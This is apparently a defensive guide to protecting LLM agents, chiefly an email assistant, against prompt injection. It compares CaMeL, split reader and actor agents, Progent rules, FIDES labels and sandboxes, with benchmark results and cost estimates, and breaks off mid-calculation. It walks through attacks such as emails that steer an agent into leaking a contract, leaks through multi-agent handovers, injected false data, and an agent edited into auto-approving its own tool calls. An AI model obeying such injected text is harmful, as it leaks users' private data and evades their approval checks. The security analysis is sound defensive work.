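For GPT-5.5, this test could show only CaMeL's drawbacks, because the attacks already failed without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the 0.0% attack success rate doesn't show that the model is immune, since AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low rate is probably due to its limited ability. It completed only about 28% of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that fails at most tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too.

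An adaptive attacker is a fairer test of what the architecture adds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated adaptive attacker. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Two other defences, based on permission rules and on tracing where values come from, reduced utility by at most 7 points.

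CaMeL also takes time. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that it ran significantly slower than defences that only mark or filter text.

### Splitting an email agent in OpenClaw

A developer can build a simpler version of the split without an interpreter or a planning language. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested one on OpenClaw, using emails from the LLMail-Inject challenge. They first tried 22,899 different attacks from the challenge on a single gpt-5-mini agent that could both read and send mail. The agent resisted 97.2% of them, and they used the 649 that succeeded to compare defences.

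Their design has a reader agent, which sees the emails but can only store a summary, and an actor agent, which can send email but sees only the summary. They also tried structured messages, which replace a free-form summary with fixed fields for the sender, the subject, a short summary and any action items.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded, out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured messages with a single agent | 92 | 14.18% |
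| Two agents with free-form summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents provided nearly all the protection. It made the largest difference in the scenario closest to the stolen contract, where the attacker wanted confidential figures from the mailbox. In that scenario, 49 of 173 attacks succeeded with structured messages alone, and none succeeded with two agents.

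The attackers wrote these emails to beat a single agent, and nobody revised them for the new design. The injected content still reached 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full design, but it didn't cause the actor to do anything. In Willison's design the privileged model never receives such text. Here the actor does, so the protection depends partly on the actor resisting it. An attacker who knew about the summary step could write an email meant to survive it.

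The comparison also makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. The study kept only the attacks that had worked on the single agent. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. Zero successes out of 649 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% for these attacks.

Cheng and Tsao didn't report how many legitimate tasks the two agents completed. The firm needs that number too, because a reader that condenses every email into a few fields may leave out details needed for a good reply.

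### What an attacker can still change

None of these designs stops false data in an email, such as a wrong delivery address, from reaching a summary or a reply. Such data may work better than injected instructions against current defences. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading agent defences, while false data that the agent took for trusted information succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. For the email assistant, the remedy is to have ordinary code take the sender's address and similar facts directly from the mail server, so that no model has to infer them from text.

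An attacker can also exploit conditions in a program. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if the quarantined model finds that a manager has approved it. An attacker can't add a payment to this program, but a false approval in an email could trigger the one already there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) examines this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a false reading can make the agent take the branch an attacker wants. The paper tests redundant checks as a partial remedy. In the email assistant, any condition that leads to a payment or an outgoing message should depend on something an outsider can't write, such as an entry in the firm's approval system.

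Splitting the work among several agents can also undo the protection, even if each agent uses CaMeL. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a coworker. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injected instruction. A coordinating agent then included the resulting summary in its request to a third agent, which could send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

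Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in the earlier table involved this kind of handover. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models. On the maintenance benchmark, the change lowered utility by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

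When an untrusted value determines which part of a program runs, CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track that influence and leave a later value labelled as trusted. A firm that adopts the published code should treat its labels as strong evidence, but still ask the user before any irreversible action.

### Tasks in which the mail has to decide

Some requests can't be planned in advance. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to the content. For the email assistant, the three levels could be:

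- "Tell Ana that I'll be ten minutes late" gives the action and all its details.
- "Pay the bill in this email" gives the action and leaves the amount and the payee to the email.
- "Do whatever Ana's email asks" leaves the action itself to the email.

Requests of the last kind are the hardest to separate and, without a defence, the most dangerous. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of task. The agent is already looking in the text for something to do, so an attacker's request fits in easily.

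Programming has many tasks like this. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent fixing failing tests, which can't know which file to change until it has read the error, and each fix can produce a different error. They also describe an agent that is collecting sales figures from a service when it gets a reply saying the service's address has changed. An ordinary agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan could only repeat the failed request unless the plan covered that case.

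Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks make isolation designs look better than they are because the prompt fully specifies most of their tasks. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. Yet CaMeL halved the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 30 fewer tasks, so at least 24 of those must have failed for some other reason. In the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Many of the lost tasks could therefore probably have been done with a fixed plan if the model had foreseen what the plan had to handle. Better planners should recover those tasks, but not tasks whose next step nobody could know in advance, which may be more common in a real mailbox than in AgentDojo.

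The hardest case for the firm is an ordinary request that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include among their examples. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, drawn from other recent emails. The user intends the sender's text to determine which private information leaves the mailbox. An honest customer and a thief could send the same message, so separating the planner from the reader doesn't show whether the assistant should answer. The assistant has to check what this particular sender is allowed to receive, or ask the user.

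### Proposals for recovering the lost tasks

Several proposals from 2026 let some information flow back to the model that acts. Xiang and colleagues would allow an agent to change its plan during a task, with a second model judging each change. The second model would receive the proposed change in a structured form, but not the text that prompted it. They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. If the email assistant needed a delivery date, for example, the program could accept a date from the order table in a supplier's message and ignore everything else. Their position paper gives no test results for these ideas. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a learned judge rules out a complete guarantee, and aim to make attacks difficult.

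For agents that operate a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* keeps the fixed plan but expands it to about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo's. Roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run in a given run of the plan. The extra branches let the agent handle more unexpected situations, but each one is also a path that a false reading could select.

Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, has the best results so far. One agent reads everything but can't act. The other has the tools but sees none of the untrusted text except a short hint at each step about what to do next. The harness limits each hint to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task, and runs a detector on it. The design assumes that a strong model is hard to hijack with so few words.

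| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

In the bug-fixing test, the untrusted text was the bug report, so an agent without hints could not tell what to fix. Short hints recovered all of the lost utility, at about twice the running cost of a single agent. The AgentDojo average combines a drop in Slack task completion, from 90.5% to 66.7%, with improvements in travel and banking.

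All the attacks in the table were fixed in advance. When Hu and colleagues attacked the bug-fixing agent with knowledge of its design, they succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. They repeated those 11 tasks five times each without another success, and concluded that chance had played a large part. The firm would still be at risk, because an attacker who can send email for free could keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, and a 200-character hint is long enough to contain a false address or bank account number. A firm that used it for email would still need a rule about where the acting agent may get a recipient's address.

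## Limiting permissions and the flow of data

Ordinary software can enforce a rule about where a recipient's address may come from, without a new kind of planner, by checking each tool call the model generates. The same software can limit which files an agent opens, whom it writes to and how much it spends. If the developer chose the right limits, they hold even when the model follows an injected instruction completely.

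### Giving the agent only what the task needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Agents often violate this principle because their login gives them more access than they need. One example is the leak through GitHub's tool server, which Willison uses to illustrate the lethal trifecta. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) attributes the leak partly to the agent's access token, which covered every repository the token's owner had authorised. The server also didn't require confirmation before reading individual files. A token limited to one repository would have prevented the agent from reading the others.

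The firm with the email assistant can derive similar limits from its inventory of harmful paths:

| Limit | Setting for the email assistant | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credential | Can read and send from one mailbox, but can't delete mail or change settings | Misuse anything in that mailbox |
| Read-only by default | The harness offers the sending tool only when the user has asked for replies | Falsify a summary |
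| Recipients | Replies go only to people already in the conversation | Send private text to a stranger who started the conversation |
| Volume and spending | At most 20 messages an hour, and no payments | Do harm with a single message |
| Expiry | The credential stops working after an hour | Act within that hour |

The mail service can enforce the credential's scope and expiry, so those limits still apply if the harness has a bug. An agent that makes purchases needs a daily spending limit as well as a cap on each payment.

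The recipient limit doesn't stop the theft of the contract. The stranger who asks for it wrote the email, so they are already part of the conversation and the limit allows a reply to them. The harness therefore also has to control what a message contains.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule checker that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the details of the call. In simplified form, rules for the email assistant might be:

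```
allow   read_mail
allow   send_email   when to in known_contacts and attachments.length == 0
forbid  delete_mail
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task. The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't change the decision on a call by rewording the email that prompted it.

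One fixed set of rules would be too loose for some requests and too strict for others, so Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. The model uses only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The policy for "email Ana an update" allows emails to Ana, while the policy for "summarise my unread mail" doesn't allow sending anything.

The agent may find during the task that it needs another tool, so the model can propose changes to the policy. Because the model may have read an injection by then, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The new policy takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of updates did in tests on the AgentDojo benchmark.

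With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% of test cases. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the software automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without updates cut the rate to 2.5%, and a security-conscious reviewer brought it to zero.

Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, reports a 2.2% attack success rate for Progent with GPT-4o. In that comparison, the agent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks without an attack and 61.2% under attack. The two papers probably tested different versions of Progent.

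The loss was far greater in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test with 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it works and follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login request on a checkout page. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
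|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions across so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until the rules blocked almost everything useful. The models tested are old, and a newer one might write better policies. An email assistant with five tools and a narrow job also does work closer to AgentDojo's tasks, but a request such as "do whatever Ana's email asks" would cause the same problem.

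### Progent against an attacker who knows about it

Adaptive attackers defeated most of the filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues, so a low attack success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence for any defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a small adaptive test of Progent, an "out-of-band" defence, meaning that it works outside the model. The researchers who ran this test work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind.

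Researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo three times and used the same model to write Progent's policies. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. When they adapted the attack to Progent, it succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, so the lower rate suggests that this attack was weak. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and didn't try stronger automated methods. Shi and colleagues also found only small increases when they adapted attacks to their own system. Progent has withstood a few adaptive attacks, but they involved far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into breaking filters.

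In the LaunchSafe test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. No attack succeeded in the email and calendar tasks even without Progent, so the test can't show how well Progent would protect an email assistant. Progent still cut completion of those tasks by about half, from 56.3% to 28.5%.

Even a perfect set of Progent rules would allow some attacks, because Progent checks the content of a call but doesn't track where that content came from. The rules above would let the assistant paste the contract's text into a message to a known contact. An attacker who had taken over that contact's account could then read it.

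### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control fills this gap by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's version, FIDES. CaMeL's interpreter uses similar labels, but developers can also add them to an ordinary agent.

One label records whether the data is trusted. The other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

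{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The harness then allows a consequential tool call only if everything that influenced the call is trusted, and sends data only to people on the data's list of readers.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to Ana, the user's manager. One of the emails is the stranger's request for the contract.

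1. The harness labels the user's request as trusted.
2. The model asks to read the mail. Only the user's request has influenced this call, so it goes ahead.
3. A wrapper around the mail tool labels each message. The stranger's email is untrusted, and its readers are the stranger and the user.
4. The messages enter the conversation, which becomes untrusted. Only the user may read everything in it.
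5. The model follows the stranger's request and opens the contract. The firm's rules allow this because reading changes nothing. The contract's readers are the user and a supplier.
6. The model asks to send the contract to the stranger. This call inherits the conversation's labels.
7. The harness refuses the call because untrusted text influenced it. The secrecy rule would also have blocked it, since the stranger isn't among the contract's readers.

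The wording of the stranger's email doesn't affect these checks. But the trust rule would also stop the assistant from sending Ana the summary the user asked for, because by then the conversation contains untrusted mail and every later call is labeled untrusted.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Costa and colleagues measured how much this spread of labels reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. They added labels and rules to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, then compared it with FIDES, which has its own planner. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

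| Set of tools | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES limits the spread of untrusted data by storing untrusted results outside the conversation, as in Willison's dual-model design, and letting a separate model answer questions about them. If the answer can only be yes or no, a policy may let it influence an action, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

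A more capable model handles these stored values better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. A developer who only wants to add labels to an existing agent should still expect results closer to those in the middle column.

The firm could avoid some of the loss by starting a new conversation for each email and applying only the secrecy rule to replies. A reply based on a supplier's own message could go back to that supplier. Once the assistant had opened the contract, it could write only to people allowed to read it. The secrecy rule limits who can receive the data but doesn't prevent injection, so a hostile email could still distort the reply or trigger another tool.

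After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, no attack achieved its goal against either labelled agent with the rules on. But the labels fitted the test unusually well, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A firm labelling its own data doesn't know which fields an attacker will use.

The LaunchSafe paper warns that in the deployed version of FIDES, a forgotten label defaults to "trusted". Developers should reverse that default so that a call with a missing label is refused and someone notices. Labels also fail if the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, because the harness treats the whole request as trusted. A separate field for pasted text could reduce that risk.

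### Sandboxes and network limits for coding agents

Rules that allow or block tools by name are less useful for a coding agent, because its command-line tool can run almost any program. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what those programs can access, whatever command the model writes.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code. The developer lists the directories the agent may use and the network hosts it may contact. Both limits are necessary. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, such as the keys for logging in to other machines. If its file access were unrestricted, it could escape the sandbox by changing certain files and then reach the network.

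According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox on Linux routes network traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that handles each connection. InfoQ (2025) reports that the sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts. That should make users less likely to approve requests without reading them, because the agent can work freely within the sandbox's limits and needs to ask only before crossing them.

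An attacker can still get data out through a permitted host. Coding agents often need to reach a site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account. If the agent's token lets it write to a public project, an injection could make the agent publish private code there without contacting a forbidden host. The developer therefore has to limit both network access and the token, which should cover only the repositories the agent needs.

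This problem is worse for the email assistant. It has to reach the mail server, which will deliver a message to anyone, so a list of permitted hosts wouldn't stop it from sending the contract to the stranger. Preventing that requires limits on recipients and content.

The directory list should also exclude the agent's own settings. An injection could make GitHub Copilot edit a settings file inside the project so that later tool calls ran without approval. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

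### Keeping connected apps apart

An assistant becomes harder to contain when it also connects to cloud storage, a calendar and other companies' apps. In the usual design, one model reads every app's description and results together, so text from one app can influence what the model does with another.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own process, model instance and memory. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and decides which apps to use. Apps can't contact each other directly. If the email app needs a file from cloud storage, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub asks the user for permission. The hub also compares the request with the plan it made before any app started, and warns the user if the request is unexpected.

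This would help if the stranger's email asked for a document in cloud storage. It wouldn't protect the contract, which is in the same mailbox as the email. IsolateGPT expressly excludes attacks that stay within one app from its scope. A developer could split the mailbox itself, for example by blocking the app that handles outside mail from the contracts folder.

For about three-quarters of the test queries, the extra steps slowed the system by less than 30%. The demands on the user may matter more. One exchange between two apps can require consent three times, although users can grant standing permission.

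*ACE* (2025) points out that earlier defences of this kind trust either the apps' descriptions or the model's choice of apps. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the injection was in a description from the malicious tool server, so someone needs to review descriptions before a hub uses them to make its plan.

### Notes that outlive their labels

Memory can undo these protections between sessions. If the email assistant saves a sentence from a stranger's message as a plain note, the label disappears, and the assistant may treat the note as its own knowledge in a later session. A credential that expires after an hour doesn't help, because the later session gets a new one.

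*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats each saved item as an input with its own source, which the harness should check whenever the agent uses the item. Each of the assistant's notes therefore needs to carry the trust label and list of readers of the email it came from. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) expect dividing memory into separate parts to be a more durable defense than filtering text. The firm could store notes about each correspondent separately and load them only when the assistant handles that person's mail. It could also delete old notes automatically, which would limit how long a planted note remains useful to an attacker.

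### Who writes the rules, and what it costs

Progent lets several parties add permanent rules, ranked by priority. A company might forbid sending customer records outside the company, the application's developer might restrict dangerous tools, and the user might protect a private folder. A lower-priority rule cannot permit a call that a higher-priority rule forbids.

Developers have to do most of this work. In Yan's study, people who had set their own rules for the assistant approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked them about, so developers shouldn't expect customers to design their own protection. Language models can draft policies, but someone still has to decide who may receive which data.

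*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand is error-prone. For example, a reasonable-looking rule that allows email to "any customer" could let an injection send one customer's prices to another. Progent includes tools that catch malformed and overlapping conditions, but they can't detect when a valid rule is too broad.

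Some decisions don't fit a fixed rule. Siu and colleagues give the example of deleting a file, which can be routine cleanup or sabotage depending on who asked for it and why. A rule based only on the action has to allow both or block both. For these actions, the harness needs labels that show where the request came from, or a person to decide.

Labels also need maintenance. Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers to label each tool's results, and adjusted the standing instructions by hand so that the model could use stored values. The firm would have to repeat some of this work whenever it added a tool or whenever a supplier changed its data format. Someone also has to review the tool calls that the rules block. If legitimate work keeps failing, staff will ask for broader permissions, and an exception made in a hurry can remain long after people have forgotten the reason for it.

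The firm can keep the work manageable by giving the assistant fewer tools. An assistant that can only read mail and save drafts needs no rules about recipients, attachments or payments, because a person sends every message. Each additional tool needs its own rules and someone to keep them up to date.

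## Deciding how much protection to add

Every protection adds expense, slows the application or makes it less useful, so the firm has to decide how much protection to use. That decision depends partly on how far it can rely on the newest models to resist injections, which is disputed. Many security specialists think developers should build every application as if injections will sometimes succeed, however good the model is. Others, including people who make the models, put more weight on how rarely injections now work.

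### How much a robust model changes the decision

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model, and limiting what the model can do. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in presenting its models as safe, also conceded in its December 2025 post on Atlas that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

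The more optimistic view relies on recent test results, such as those that led Boris Cherny to say that "Opus 5 is very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder went further and suggested that the model may have solved the problem for browsers, but the zero attack success rate behind that headline depended on auto mode, so it is better evidence for adding protections than for leaving them out.

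Cherny's comment also came before the stronger Shade attacker reached a 90.93% success rate against Opus 5 in coding. In February, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6, an older model, had failed in a constrained coding environment. The tests differ, so the Opus 5 result doesn't mean that models got worse, but it does show that a zero success rate in one test is little evidence of how a model will hold up against the next attacker.

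Anthropic's results don't show whether attacks developed on one application work on another. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, offers some evidence that they can. CAISI staff and testers from Britain's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The attack success rate per test case rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the best new one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and chat environments. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the firm's assistant in detail, though newer models may resist such transfers better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

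A robust model is still worth having. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, but some far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks that worked on the robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, while the reverse was much less common, so a firm that picks a less robust model is also exposed to attacks people developed against more robust ones.

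The best argument against the cautious view is the small number of recorded incidents. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection wouldn't make its top ten if incidents alone determined the ranking. It says few successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop injections. That could be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, so we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

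Limiting an agent's permissions makes sense under either explanation. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, who says expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. An agent with too much access can do damage through an ordinary mistake, so developers have a reason to restrict it even if they doubt that anyone will attack.

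### Small losses and ruinous ones

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Cherny compared models and didn't claim that developers can drop their guardrails. Willison (2026) accepts that training helps, and objects to deployment where the damage would be irreversible. Both positions are compatible with a simple formula for the average loss in a year:

expected loss = *n* × *p* × *c*

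where *n* is the number of attacks that reach the model, *p* the share that succeed and *c* the cost of each success. A more robust model lowers *p*. Limits on tools and data mostly lower *c*.

If each successful attack costs little and is reversible, the average is a good guide, and lowering *p* saves money. A firm that would have to close after one successful attack can't rely on the average in the same way, because it may not survive long enough for good years to offset the bad one.

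CAISI's tests show why developers need to consider *p* and *c* separately for each kind of harm. Five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files for ransom, succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns developers to take it seriously because it would do much more damage. Running a malicious program was easy to trigger and highly damaging, so it deserves attention first.

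### What official guidance and the law expect

The NCSC advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model. To estimate the worst case, developers should imagine giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. The post also recommends a rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to read the user's contracts, so a model processing the stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either.

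The post also recommends that developers keep enough records to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output. Attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, and their early attempts may show up as failed tool calls. For the email assistant, ten blocked attempts to send a file to the same address are worth an alert even if no data leaked.

OWASP keeps separate risk lists for language model applications and for agents. The agent list introduces "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce such limits while an agent runs.

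Some platform owners give more specific advice. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* recommends giving the model a tool that finds one contact by name, rather than access to the whole address book. It also tells developers to require the user's approval before the model sends a message or makes a purchase.

The recent NIST document most relevant to prompt injection is a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of attacks and mitigations. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary and doesn't set a level of protection that an application must reach. According to a NIST (2026) bulletin, the draft focuses on attacks on agents. NIST's recent documents are easy to miss in a search because they use "SI", for "super intelligence", where older ones used "AI". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand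 AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the president's campaign for the new name.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers agents that exceed their instructions on their own. Its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it isn't guidance on prompt injection, though its title might lead developers to think it is. Its advice on monitoring and shutting down agents could still be useful. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, co-wrote it.

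None of this guidance is binding. The EU AI Act is, but its cybersecurity rule, *Article 15* (European Commission), covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but this requirement seems to cover it, as does a later reference to inputs designed to cause model errors. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in applying Article 15 and Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

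The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A developer using older compliance advice may have the wrong deadline.

The Act places the duty on the "provider". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this means the developer of the AI system. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model can therefore be the tool's provider, and can't assume that the model's maker will meet the duty for it.

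| Document | Who it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC post | Developers, security teams and the people responsible for the risk | Advice, published December 2025 |
| OWASP list for language models | Developers, architects and security teams | Voluntary, published August 2026 |
| OWASP list for agents | Organisations that build or deploy agents | Voluntary, published December 2025 |
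| NIST draft on attacks | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 |
| US practices on agent incidents | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary, published October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Law, but doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |

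An ordinary email assistant would normally fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Regardless of the Act's delay, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still requires the firm to protect personal data in the mailbox with security suited to the risk.

### Three applications with different exposure

The firm can apply all this to its email assistant. Two other applications help show how much the protection needed depends on exposure. One summarises public documents and has no tools. The other is a coding agent that can run commands and holds login credentials.

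| | Document summariser | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Public documents | Nearly all incoming mail | Bug reports, web pages, other people's code |
| Private data within reach | None | The mailbox | Source code and credentials |
| What it can change | Nothing | It can send, archive and delete mail | Anything its commands and credentials allow |
| Worst plausible result | A reader believes something false | A confidential document reaches a stranger | An attacker takes over live systems |

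### The document summariser

The harness downloads a document the user chose, and the model returns a summary. The model can't open other pages or remember anything afterwards, so an injected instruction can only distort the summary or add something to it, such as a link to a fraudulent website.

Suppose that 1,000 hostile documents reach the summariser in a year and that a spoiled summary costs a reader $1 of wasted time. Both numbers are invented. Even if every attack succeeded, the yearly loss would be

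1,000 × 1 × $1 = $1,000

A detector that cost $2,000 a year to run would never pay for itself, whatever the model's attack success rate, so the developer doesn't need a published rate to decide.

A few simple measures are still worthwhile. The harness should display the summary as plain text, without images or working links, and put a link to the original document beside it so that readers can check. It can also reject output that is much longer than a summary should be. Marking the document as untrusted adds almost nothing to the running cost. The summariser takes no actions, so it doesn't need an approval step or a separate planning model.

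This result depends on what people do with the summary. The NCSC post gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides text in their CV telling the system to approve them for interview. That system may have no tools either, but its output affects who gets a job. If it is sold in the EU, it is also likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Its developer should have a person read the CVs near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest, and should compare the model's scores with and without hidden text.

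### The email assistant

For the email assistant, the firm has to estimate how often attacks succeed and what they would cost. In this list, only the attack success rate comes from a published test. The other figures are invented and cover all the firm's customers combined.

- **Attacks:** 1,000 hostile emails reach the assistant in a year.
- **Small harms:** 900 of them aim to distort a summary or archive a message, and each success costs $100 to put right.
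- **Theft:** 100 of them ask for private documents, and each success costs $50,000.
- **Attack success rate:** 0.1% of attempts succeed, as on the competition benchmark for Claude Fable 5.1. The calculation uses the same rate for both kinds of attack.
- **Detector:** it stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and costs $2,000 a year including the time spent on false alarms.
- **Restricted sending:** it costs $10,000 a year in engineering and lost convenience, and reduces the cost of each theft to $500.

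Restricted sending follows the NCSC's rule about privileges. The model that drafts a reply reads only the conversation it is replying to, and ordinary code fills in the recipients. If a customer needs a document, the user attaches it. A thief can get only what was already in the conversation, which is why the assumed cost of a theft falls so far.

With free sending and no detector, the expected yearly loss is

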